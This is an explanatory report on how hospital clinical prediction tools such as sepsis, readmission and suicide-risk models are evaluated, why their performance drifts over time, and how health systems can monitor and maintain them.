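# How clinical prediction tools should be sold and maintained: compared with software, imaging devices, sequencers and drugs

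## What is a clinical prediction tool, and what does maintaining one involve?

A clinical prediction tool is a statistical or machine-learning model that turns a patient's data into an estimated risk, together with the software and workflow that deliver the estimate to staff. Hospitals use these tools to estimate how likely a patient is to develop sepsis (an extreme response to infection that damages the organs), return to the hospital soon after going home, or die. Some are point scores that a nurse could add up on paper. Others run inside the electronic health record and recalculate every inpatient's score every 15 minutes.

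Developers work out the link between data and risk from past patients, but patients, treatments and record-keeping keep changing. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that any study of a model's accuracy therefore describes only one place at one time, and that nobody can declare a model permanently valid. Drift usually means a change over time in a tool's performance, or in the data and practice that its performance depends on. After installation, somebody has to watch for drift, repair the tool, get the repair approved and occasionally switch the tool off. The name for this continuing work, curation, comes from *Learning and Predicting from Dynamic Models for COVID-19 Patient Monitoring* (Wang, Bowring and colleagues, 2021). The Johns Hopkins team built such models early in the pandemic and pointed out that tools like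 theirs come with no arrangement for curation.

### From past records to the bedside

Developers begin with old records that already contain the outcome. They need a rule for deciding who had the event, which for sepsis is awkward, because no single test settles it. A common rule, Sepsis-3, looks for a suspected infection (staff took a culture and gave antibiotics) at about the same time as a marked worsening in a score of organ function. The developers then fit a model. In logistic regression, the traditional kind, the risk *p* comes from a weighted sum of the patient's measurements:

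log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

A computer picks the weights *b* that best fit what happened to the past patients. Newer methods, such as ensembles of decision trees and deep neural networks, replace the weighted sum with more flexible models that are harder to interpret. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes Sepsis Watch, a deep neural network that Duke University Hospital developed from 42,000 inpatient encounters and 32 million data points. It estimates the chance that a patient will meet Duke's definition of sepsis within the next four hours.

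Most tools have a threshold for action, because a predicted risk changes nothing unless somebody acts on it. *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes* gives the example of QRISK, a British score for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, where a risk above 10% prompts action. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, insist that the threshold should be chosen on medical rather than statistical grounds. Acting at a 10% risk means accepting up to nine needless interventions for each useful one, and only people who know the harm of a missed case and of a false alarm can judge whether that is acceptable.

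One example is the Epic Sepsis Model, the most widespread sepsis score in American hospitals. Epic Systems, whose electronic health record many of those hospitals use, released the second version in 2022. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were running this version, and more than 100 organisations were still on the first, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Staff enter vital signs, orders and medications as they would anyway, and the laboratory files its results. Every 15 minutes, the software turns 66 features of the record into a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 30 does not mean a 30% risk (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*).

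Epic suggests a sepsis score threshold of 25 for a first evaluation and leaves the final choice to each health system. Wong and colleagues found that catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, with each running a version tuned to its own patients. Epic also advises hospitals to disregard first-hour scores for patients without a blood count, advice that applied to 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

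Each hospital decides what happens when a patient's score crosses the alert threshold. *Alert to Action* (Fixler, Oliaro and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure at Ochsner Health in Louisiana, which began using Epic's algorithm in 2021, before the second version existed. Ochsner sorted patients into four risk categories and interrupted staff only for the top two. The nurse who received an alert answered three questions in turn: whether the symptoms suggested infection, whether at least two listed signs were present, and whether any organ was failing for reasons other than a chronic condition. If all three answers were yes, the nurse could order a lactate test, check vital signs more often and start a timer that the whole team could see. If any answer was no, the alert was silenced for 24 hours.

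Over six months, staff at 14 facilities began 1,959 of these screenings. The nurse answered yes three times in 237 of them, and the treatment protocol started in 39 of those. In 182 of the other 198, the patient was already getting appropriate care. Fixler and colleagues report an action rate of 16%, which is the 39 as a share of the 237, but only 2% of all the screenings led to the protocol.

Duke's system, Sepsis Watch, instead shows every emergency patient as a coloured card on a tablet, and a nurse from the rapid response team reads the charts of the high-risk ones and telephones the physician. One physician told Sandhu and colleagues that ordering blood cultures reliably brought a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later, when the doctor had already thought of infection. Such procedures for handling alerts are not especially new. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify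 patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department that in 2009 was preparing to page its charge nurse whenever a model's probability reached 0.05. These procedures are part of the tool, so a hospital that changes the silencing rule or the person who takes the call has changed the tool, even if the model stays the same.

### Measuring performance on 10,000 patients

Suppose a hospital runs a tool on 10,000 patients, 400 of whom will have the event the tool predicts. The tool flags 1,000 patients, including 200 of those 400.

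| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 8,800 | 9,000 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who go on to have the event. Here it is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%, so staff review five patients for each true case. Sensitivity, the share of events that the tool catches, is 200 out of 400, or 50%. These figures are realistic. Wong and colleagues found PPVs between 13% and 26% for the second version of Epic's sepsis model when the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases. The first version had looked worse in an earlier study of admitted patients, with a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*.

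A higher threshold usually raises PPV but lowers sensitivity. LACE, a published readmission score, adds up points for length of stay, acuity of admission, comorbidity and emergency visits. In the hospital data used in *Evaluating the predictive strength of the LACE index*, about 36% of patients with 11 points or more were readmitted, compared with 8% of patients overall. Yet three-quarters of all readmissions were among patients with fewer than 11 points. PPV also depends on how common the event is. If only 200 of the 10,000 patients were going to have the event, and the tool still flagged the same proportions of patients with and without it, PPV would fall from 20% to about 11%.

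Discrimination is how well the tool ranks patients who will have the event above those who will not. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, also AUC or the c-statistic). It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient from the 400 who have the event has a higher predicted risk than one from the 9,600 who do not. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so dividing them all by 100 would not change it, even though no patient would then reach the threshold.

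Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which events occur. If a tool is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% will have the event. The simplest check is the observed-to-expected ratio (O:E), which is the number of events that occur divided by the sum of the predicted risks. If the predicted risks of 10,000 patients add up to 500 and 400 events occur, O:E is 0.8 and the tool overestimates risk. A tool with an O:E of 1 can still be badly calibrated, because risks that are too high for some patients and too low for others can cancel out. Tools that rank patients well are often badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model of death from COVID-19 that researchers tested in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. It ranked patients fairly well, with a pooled c-statistic of 0.77, but its pooled O:E was 0.65, and in a new setting the O:E could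 plausibly be anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89.

None of these numbers shows that patients are better off. Efficacy here means whether using the tool improves care or patients' outcomes, and in their 2024 guidance Van Calster and colleagues say flatly that good discrimination and calibration cannot justify putting a model into practice. They recommend adding a measure that prices the errors, such as net benefit:

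net benefit = true positives / *N* − (false positives / *N*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

where *N* is the number of patients and *t* the threshold. If the hospital in the example flags patients at a 10% risk, net benefit is 0.02 − 0.08 × (1/9), or about 0.011, the equivalent of 111 true cases per 10,000 patients with no false alarms. Flagging everybody would give −0.067. Even so, the formula takes for granted that acting on a true alert helps. If doctors were already treating most of the 200, the tool achieved little, and only a comparison of care with and without it can settle the matter. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 encounters, but did not design their study to measure the effect on deaths.

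Efficiency is how much staff time and money the tool uses for each useful result. If a review takes ten minutes, the 1,000 reviews take 167 hours, or 50 minutes per true case. This calculation counts each patient once, but a score that refreshes every 15 minutes can flag the same patient repeatedly. At the Tufts hospitals around Boston, Tuttle and colleagues found six false alerts for every true one when they counted by hospital stay, and 24 by prediction. The AUC was 0.86 by stay and 0.62 by prediction. A hospital that sees only the per-stay figures will badly underestimate the work involved.

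### Fixed or learning, owned or open

Most tools are static, meaning their weights change only when somebody revises them. A continuously learning model adjusts its own weights as new patients arrive, for instance by starting from its earlier estimates and gradually discounting old data. A static model can still produce new scores often. Epic's score changes every 15 minutes because the patient's data change, while the model stays the same.

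Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, describe a range of approaches, from infrequent updates to fully dynamic models. EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, went 13 years between its first and second versions, while QRISK is updated yearly. Other models are monitored constantly and revised when the monitoring shows a need. Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, developed a fully dynamic model for COVID-19 patients. Dynamic models react fastest, but they can give two patients with identical data different risk estimates on different days, and Jenkins and colleagues concede that methods for validating them are lacking.

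Who can maintain a tool depends on who owns it. A hospital that builds a tool in-house, as Duke did, has the model, the data and the people who understand both. Because a score such as LACE is openly published, anyone can recompute or adjust it, but nobody in particular is responsible for maintaining it. A proprietary tool belongs to a vendor whose licence limits what the hospital may inspect or change, although Epic lets hospitals tune the second version of its tool to their own past patients. Tools also move between these categories. Wang and colleagues describe how university researchers commonly form a company, seek approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, and license the software back to the institution where they developed it.

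### Five duties and an open question

Keeping a tool in use comes down to five duties, and any way of selling one has to assign each of them to somebody.

The first is detecting decline. According to *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024), health systems have by default relied on complaints from users. Davis and colleagues would keep complaints as a last resort, because by the time users complain, staff have lost trust and patients may have been at risk. They want software that tracks performance in the background and a team that watches for foreseeable trouble, such as a new clinical guideline or an update to the record system.

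Then someone must make a change, which may be as small as reconnecting a data field or as large as retraining, which means re-estimating the model on newer data. Either change requires skill, data on recent outcomes and access to the model. Wang and colleagues also call for records that let staff trace every prediction to the software version and training data that produced it.

Authorising the change is a separate duty because a fix can do harm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* warns that frequent updates may introduce new biases and that guidance on updating is scarce. For a model that is updated continuously, Jenkins and colleagues propose validating the updating system instead of each version.

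Ending a tool's use gets less attention than it should. *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* recommends a life cycle that includes replacement, and *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* proposes rewarding teams for ending harmful projects as well as for running durable ones. In practice, ward staff come to rely on a tool's alerts. Wong and colleagues could not run Epic's two versions silently side by side, which would have allowed a cleaner comparison, because the hospitals depended on the alerts for care.

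Finally, someone has to pay for maintenance. *Machine learning and AI research for Patient Benefit* (Vollmer, Mateen and colleagues, 2018) includes the costs of building and maintaining a model in its twenty questions for any health model. Jenkins and colleagues list low cost as an advantage of updating a model only occasionally or never, and funding as an obstacle to any more regular updating.

The division of these duties is settled for other products that hospitals buy. A software vendor writes and ships new versions, and the customer pays for support and decides when to install them. The maker of a CT scanner services it under contract, while the hospital's own physicists and engineers check its output. The manufacturer of a DNA sequencer is responsible for the machine, and the laboratory for the tests it runs on it. A drug company must show that its drug is safe and effective before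 selling it and keep collecting reports of harm afterwards, and a regulator can take the drug off the market.

Prediction tools have no such division. When Wang and colleagues wrote their paper, even Johns Hopkins had no standard procedures for validating new decision-support tools, though it had them for new medical devices. Near the end of the paper, they asked, "Should data science tools be sold like software, imagers, sequencers or drugs?"

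## Why and how fast do prediction tools deteriorate in use?

How much maintenance a tool needs depends on what goes wrong with it and how quickly. Some models rank patients almost as well after nine or ten years as when they were new. But a suicide-risk tool at Vanderbilt University Medical Center abruptly went from one true case in every 19 flagged patients to one in 136, although the model had not changed.

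Five kinds of change can cause drift. The hospital's patients may become older or sicker. The event the tool predicts may become rarer or more common. Better treatment may change the link between a patient's measurements and the outcome. A new diagnosis code or laboratory kit may change what the recorded numbers mean. The hospital may start using the tool on patients its developers did not design it for. These changes often occur together, but they harm the tool's predictions in different ways.

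### Patient mix and the link to the outcome

A model estimates P(*y* | *x*), the probability of an outcome *y* for a patient with measurements *x*. The patients who come through the door follow a joint distribution:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*)

Here P(*x*) is the patient mix. Covariate shift is a change in this mix, and concept drift is a change in P(*y* | *x*). A good model still works fairly well under covariate shift if its developers had data on enough patients of each kind, because its estimate for any given patient is still right. Concept drift makes the estimates wrong.

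Van Calster and colleagues cite the record of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery, in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Patients grew older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, so the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, probably in large part because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare improved. The ratio of observed to expected deaths therefore fell from 0.73 to 0.37, which means that by the end EuroSCORE was predicting nearly three deaths for each one that occurred. Yet its c-statistic, which measures how well it separates higher-risk from lower-risk patients, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no downward trend.

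A change in the mix of patients can also make a tool worse at ranking them by risk. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* describes a model that predicts death after surgery, whose developers had used data from both inpatients and outpatients. Its AUROC was modestly lower when it ran live on inpatients alone. Some drop would be expected, because healthy day patients are easy to tell apart from very ill inpatients, and the patients left without them are more alike in risk. The lower figure may therefore have little to do with the model's age.

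Sometimes a tool's performance drops only briefly. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) recorded 2.9 million predictions from an Epic model of missed appointments at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. During heat waves, floods and winter storms, the share of missed appointments rose by 5.5 percentage points on average, and the model's AUROC, 0.646 on ordinary days, fell by as much as 0.084. A hospital that retrained its model after every such dip would be adjusting it to temporary conditions.

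### Fewer events, more false alarms

As the earlier example of 10,000 patients showed, PPV falls when the event becomes rarer, even if the tool ranks patients exactly as well as before. The formula is:

PPV = *s* × *r* / (*s* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*))

where *s* is the sensitivity, *r* the event rate and *f* the false positive rate, meaning the share of patients without the event whom the tool flags anyway. In the example, *s* was 50% and *f* was 8.3%.

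If the event rate falls from 4% to 3% while *s* and *f* stay the same, the tool flags 150 of the 300 patients who will have the event and about 808 of the 9,700 who will not. PPV drops from 20% to 15.7% (150 out of 958). Staff review 6.4 patients for each true case instead of 5, which is over a quarter more work per case.

The AUROC has not changed, because it does not depend on how many patients have the event. Calibration has worsened, because predictions that used to be right on average are now too high. All of this can happen without a flaw in the model. The event rate may even have fallen because care improved, but the lower PPV still means extra reviews.

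### Five years of the Care Assessment Needs score

The largest study of drift in a nationally used tool closely matches this arithmetic. The Veterans Health Administration (VA), the largest health system in the United States, computes a Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score every week for more than 5 million veterans in primary care. The software estimates each veteran's probability of going into hospital or dying within 90 days and converts it to a percentile from 0 to 99. Several VA programmes treat a score of 90 or more as high risk.

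Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, examined version 2.5 of the algorithm, a logistic regression that the VA trained on records from 2016 and put into use in January 2019. They took one score per veteran each December from 2016 to 2020 and checked what had happened to the veteran by the following March, which gave them 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans. They recalculated every score with the original weights instead of using the scores staff had seen at the time, and they included veterans in hospital, whom the live tool skips.

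The table gives the results at the 90th percentile. The paper reports some of the percentages, and the rest are calculated from its yearly counts.

| Date of score | Event rate | PPV | Sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 3.8% | 18.3% | 48.4% | 89.9% |
| December 2017 | 3.9% | 18.7% | 48.2% | 89.9% |
| December 2018 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 47.3% | 89.8% |
| December 2019 | 3.1% | 15.7% | 50.2% | 90.0% |
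| December 2020 | 3.0% | 14.3% | 48.0% | 89.9% |

PPV fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and the false positive rate rose from 8.5% to 8.8%. Kolla and colleagues put the rise at 18,288 additional false positives, about 4% of the roughly 470,000 in the last year. Accuracy, the share of all veterans the tool classified correctly, was the same at the end as at the start despite this decline, because about 88% of veterans were true negatives and they dominate the calculation. The AUC was also stable, but calibration was poor among the veterans with the highest predicted risks, the group staff act on.

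Most of the fall in PPV comes from the lower event rate. With the 2016 sensitivity and false positive rate and the 2020 event rate, the formula gives a PPV of about 14.9%. Much of the rest of the fall comes from the percentile scale. A score of 90 or more always flags a tenth of veterans, however healthy they are as a group, so when fewer veterans go on to be admitted to hospital, the flagged tenth includes more who will not be.

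The timing of the drift is less clear than the paper suggests. Kolla and colleagues found no significant change in any measure between 2016 and 2018, but a further fall in PPV of 1.4 points between 2019 and 2020, and linked the drift to COVID-19. The largest single fall in PPV, from 18.4% to 15.7%, came between 2018 and 2019, which neither comparison covered. Even the scores from December 2019 concern events only up to March 2020, and most of that period had passed before the pandemic disrupted American hospitals, so COVID-19 can hardly be the whole explanation. The tool went live in January 2019, and a tool that directs care to high-risk patients may prevent some of the events it predicts, but the study could not test for that. The evidence of stability is also limited, because the stable years fall almost entirely before anybody was using the tool, and the tool was trained on data from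 2016.

Kolla and colleagues also tried to reduce the drift by retraining the model on the 2016 records without the inputs they had linked to it. Nineteen inputs had shifted markedly by 2020, including telehealth use, office visits, hospital admissions, bed-days, blood pressure and two blood tests. They left the linked inputs out all together, then one type at a time, but the drift was no smaller on any measure. This was unlikely to work, because leaving out an input does not address the shortage of events.

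The decline affected a measure that VA managers use, the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit. This share barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020, but the proportion of false positives among those who got a visit rose from 61% to 69%. Managers could not have seen from the measure alone that the group it described had changed. The visits to false positives were not necessarily wasted, since someone can benefit from palliative care without being hospitalized or dying within 90 days.

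### New codes and new test kits

A model can also go wrong when the patients and their illnesses stay the same but the numbers in their records change meaning. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses a model with 48 inputs to choose which chronically ill patients its nurses should follow up. Clalit trained it in 2020 to predict hospital admission over the following year. One input is the patient's latest value of lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that leaks from damaged cells. In March 2023, Clalit's laboratories switched to a new LDH test kit. Software that monitors the model's inputs detected a shift in the LDH values in the middle of that year, and an investigation traced it to the kit.

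Noori and colleagues simulated what would have followed. They ran the model every three months up to September 2024, with and without a correction for the new kit. The effect built up gradually, presumably because a patient's old value stays in the record until the next test. After 18 months, nearly 10% of patients would have had their predicted risk shifted by more than 0.1 percentage points, and about 1% by more than one point. On these numbers, it was a near miss at most, though Noori and colleagues present it as a warning that small shifts can become clinically meaningful errors. They add, more convincingly, that the same change in a more influential input could have done real harm.

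It is hard to predict which changes will matter. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* found no shift after two hospitals moved to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, although such an upgrade would be expected to disrupt a model. Data can also shift without any change in laboratory equipment. At another hospital, this happened when staff changed how many tests they ordered for BNP, a marker of heart failure, and D-dimer, a marker of blood clots.

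A change in coding can affect many of a tool's inputs at once. In October 2015, American hospitals replaced the ICD-9 system of diagnosis codes with ICD-10, which is far more detailed. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) developed models of suicide attempts from the records of Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, and tested them on patients from 2020. A model that used all records up to 2019 had an AUC of 0.888, compared with 0.824 for one that used records only up to 2015. The second model was also four years older, so the effect of the new codes can't be separated from the effect of age. Related codes from both systems had already been grouped into broader diagnoses, so a model that relied on the raw codes might well have done worse.

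### A tool that reached new patients

The Vanderbilt case from the start of this section involved neither worse data nor an ageing model. In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) followed two models in the medical center's live record system, using the predictions it had stored at the time.

One was LACE+, an extended version of the LACE readmission score. Its developers built it on patients in Ontario, and Vanderbilt calibrated it to its own patients. From January 2018, the monthly ratio of observed to expected readmissions (O:E) fluctuated without a significant trend for two and a half years. It may have drifted downwards in the final year of data, to March 2022. Vanderbilt used LACE+ to judge the quality of its care, and fewer readmissions than predicted could mean either a worse model or better care. The count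 also omits patients who were readmitted to a different hospital.

The other model, VSAIL, estimates the risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days. Davis and colleagues measured its performance by the number needed to screen, which is the inverse of PPV. In the model's first year of use, the median monthly number needed to screen was 19, a PPV of about 5%. In February 2021, Vanderbilt began applying the model to a much broader group of patients, and the median rose to 136, a PPV of 0.7%. The number was only 22 among the kind of patients the model had served from the start.

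The model was doing about as well as ever where it had started out, but the overall figure alone would have suggested that it had collapsed and needed retraining. The simplest explanation for the decline elsewhere is again the event rate, since suicidal behaviour is presumably much rarer in a broad population, although the model may also rank the new patients less well. Davis and colleagues think 136 may still be workable. That depends on how long each screening takes and how serious the consequences of a missed case are.

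### How fast does performance decline?

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built models on patients admitted to VA hospitals in 2003 to predict sudden loss of kidney function during their stay, then tested them on admissions up to 2012. According to Van Calster and colleagues' summary, the c-statistic held at around 0.75 throughout, but every model overestimated the risk by a growing margin. Over the same period, the incidence of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, patients became older, and more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes.

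*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a Vanderbilt thesis on the same research, compared seven methods for predicting kidney injury and death within 30 days. Calibration deteriorated with all seven, but less with random forests (large collections of decision trees) and neural networks than with regressions.

More recent studies also mostly find that ranking holds up while calibration worsens. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* used records from Hong Kong's public hospitals to train a separate model on each year from 2008 to 2017, and tested all ten on patients from 2018. The 2008 model had an AUROC of 0.852 and the 2017 model 0.878. The 2013 model did best, at 0.881, so more recent training data did not always produce a better model. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* followed a 2016 model of severe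 tooth loss through American health surveys up to 2024. Its AUC fell only from 0.864 to 0.850, while its O:E fell from 1.01 to 0.79. The model was applied to survey data and was not a hospital tool, but its calibration worsened much more than its ranking, as happened with kidney injury.

The strongest evidence for stability comes from Germany. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes six models of sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury, built for two hospitals and tested on later patients up to 2021. Neither AUROC nor net benefit at the relevant thresholds differed significantly between years, even during the pandemic. However, calibration shifted in some of the sepsis and delirium models.

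The workload was less stable. At the community hospital, the share of stays with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the share with sepsis stayed at 1.7%. There were therefore about ten patients with alerts for each sepsis case, up from seven. The researchers think this probably happened because each patient's record contained more and more observations. Their results should be read with some caution because most of them work for Dedalus, which sells hospital software, and they were testing their own models. However, they did publish the unflattering rise in alerts.

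Other studies find faster decline. To measure ageing, Xiong and colleagues compared each old suicide-risk model with a new one on the same patients:

loss = (AUC of new model − AUC of old model) / (AUC of new model − 0.5)

Subtracting 0.5 expresses the loss as a share of the model's advantage over random ranking. Models that pooled all earlier records lost about 5% of this advantage in two years and 12% in eight. Models trained on a single year lost more than 17% in eight years. If the new model had an AUC of 0.80, a 12% loss would put the old one at about 0.76. On the same scale, the oldest Hong Kong model lost about 7% in nine years. Xiong and colleagues' figures cover only ranking, and they had a reason to show ordinary models ageing badly because they were promoting their own method, which lost under 8% in eight years.

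The most worrying recent evidence comes from *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026), which followed four tools in live use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody altered the models or their thresholds during that time. The table includes the calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated.

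| What the system predicts | AUROC before launch | AUROC after month 6 | Slope before launch | Slope in first 6 months | Slope after month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Poor outcome after a scan | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

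In the first two systems, calibration worsened within months, when the AUROC had fallen by only 0.01. The decline was associated much more strongly with missing and late data than with changes in the patients. Recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished nursing notes were increasingly missing when the software calculated a risk. A single author reported this association in four anonymous systems, and outsiders cannot check it. But it suggests a cause that studies of cleaned-up research data would miss.

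A model can also become out of date for some groups of patients while its overall score still looks fine. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (2023) compared models with their predecessors from a year earlier and searched for groups in which the older model did badly. AUC fell much more in those groups than in the population as a whole, though some gap is inevitable when researchers search for the worst-affected groups.

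Every prediction model probably has an expiry date, usually an implicit one, as Van Calster and colleagues write, but none of this evidence would let a vendor specify that date. It would be more than nine years for ranking patients by risk of death in Hong Kong's intensive care units, a few months for the calibration of Kopanitsa's sepsis system, and the day of the wider rollout for VSAIL. The sharpest drops in performance followed particular events, so they can't be predicted from the calendar. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues describe a hospital that switched off its sepsis alerts early in the pandemic after the number of alerts more than doubled. In their 2017 kidney injury study, Davis and colleagues advised hospitals to respond to periods of rapid drift and not rely only on updates every year or two.

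### Can old records stand in for live use?

Most of these studies are retrospective. The researchers took a finished set of records, trained a model on the early years and simulated its use in the later ones. Davis and colleagues criticized the field for this in 2022. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a recent review, also found few studies that tracked a model for more than 12 months.

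Old records are probably a fair guide to the effects of slow changes in patients and event rates, since a live tool would have been used on the same people, with the same outcomes. Some direct checks are reassuring. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues had earlier compared their models on old records and in live use, and the average AUROC was 94.8% on old records and 94.2% in live use. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that a length-of-stay model ran silently on live admissions at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London for six months and matched its original test results. Six months is a short time, though, and in silent mode nobody acts on the predictions.

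Retrospective studies reveal much less about how data reach a tool in use. The German team assessed its models at the end of each hospital stay, when the record was most complete, because the diagnosis codes did not show when an illness had begun. Doctors need the prediction earlier than that. The VA study recalculated its scores from stored data, so it could not detect any faults in the weekly runs. Old records also don't show decisions about how a live tool is used, such as Vanderbilt's decision to extend VSAIL to more patients.

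Tests on old records can miss flaws that appear in live use, as happened with BEACON, a model that warns of failing circulation or breathing in an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland. Noori and colleagues logged its live predictions for 212 admissions and found that the predicted risk fell as the latest laboratory result got older. Even for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, it fell from 0.18 when the result was less than two hours old to 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had partly learned that doctors order tests when they are worried, so it predicted a lower risk when there was no recent test. Its developers had suspected this and checked for it on old records, where the effect looked minor, but they had left out the moments when lactate or blood pressure readings were missing, which is when the problem arises. The flaw was there from the first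 day, and it would cause drift as soon as the unit's doctors began ordering fewer tests.

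## How can a health system tell whether a tool still works?

A hospital can check five things: the tool's input data, its predictions, their accuracy once outcomes are known, how staff respond, and what happens to patients. It can find a fault in the data the same day, but may need years to measure an effect on deaths. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration and European authorities stress monitoring but do not specify how to detect drift.

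### From incoming data to patients' outcomes

A tool's inputs are the quickest to check. Software can count missing values, track the average of each laboratory test and record how old a result is when the tool uses it. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, point out that such checks work even when the outcome is hard to measure or arrives late. Clalit found the effect of its new LDH test kit this way. Checks on timing may be especially worthwhile, because late data were linked to decline in Kopanitsa's four systems.

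Input checks can produce too many alarms and still miss serious problems. If a hospital checked each of the Epic Sepsis Model's 66 inputs daily, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm per check, it would get about 24 false alarms a year. Many real shifts in the inputs are also harmless. Yet when better treatment makes a tool's predictions too high, the inputs may not change at all.

Some developers also track how much each input contributes to the predictions, but Feng and colleagues warn against reading too much into this. If blood pressure starts to contribute more, patients' readings have moved into a range to which the model gives more weight. This can happen even when blood pressure has become a worse guide to the outcome.

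The predictions are available just as quickly, so a hospital can watch their average, their spread and the number of patients above the threshold. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) proposes giving each hospital that uses a model its own monitoring program, with a time window and checking frequency suited to the hospital's patient volume. The system rates the severity of drift by how many of these programs detect it. Drift at only one hospital would suggest a local fault, while drift at all of them would suggest a problem with the model or a wider change in medicine.

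A change in a tool's predictions doesn't necessarily mean the tool is wrong, since scores should rise if patients get sicker. A percentile cutoff also flags the same share of patients even when the predictions or their accuracy change. The VA tool's PPV, for example, fell by four points while it continued to flag a tenth of veterans.

Accuracy is a more direct test, but the hospital has to wait for patients' outcomes to measure it. For a tool that predicts readmission within 30 days, the outcomes of patients discharged in January are complete only in early March. For a ten-year score such as QRISK, the version in use would probably be replaced before the outcomes were known. Feng and colleagues suggest checking how well a tool for 30-day survival predicts survival to day five. Day-five survival does not have to meet the standards for substitute outcomes in treatment trials, because a false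 alarm is much less serious when monitoring a tool. Kopanitsa also argues that partial or delayed outcomes can support regular checks of calibration.

The tool can influence which outcomes staff record. If they order more blood cultures for patients with a sepsis alert, they will find more of the sepsis in that group. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar risk with readmission, where hospitals may more readily readmit emergency patients whom the tool called high-risk. Both effects make a tool look more accurate than it is. To guard against this, clinicians can review a random sample of unflagged patients, as *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends for AI systems that grade clinical notes.

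A health system can see how staff respond to a tool within days. The record system can log how many alerts staff dismiss, how long they take to respond and how often an alert leads to new treatment. A falling response rate may mean that the alerts are wrong, come at a bad moment or go to the wrong person, so someone has to ask the staff why. In their 2022 paper, Davis and colleagues note that users may spot a failing tool before the monitoring software does. Users can also report that a tool has stopped being useful even if its accuracy hasn't changed. But response rates are weak evidence of accuracy, because staff can follow a bad tool or ignore a good one.

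The effect on patients matters most and is the hardest to measure. Deaths and readmissions change for many reasons, so a hospital needs to know what would have happened to similar patients without the tool. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a paper about generative AI written mostly by Google employees, still treats monitoring health outcomes as a long-term goal.

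### Vanderbilt's four approaches

The Vanderbilt group's 2024 framework sorts maintenance into preventive, preemptive, responsive and reactive work. Davis and colleagues want health systems to combine all four.

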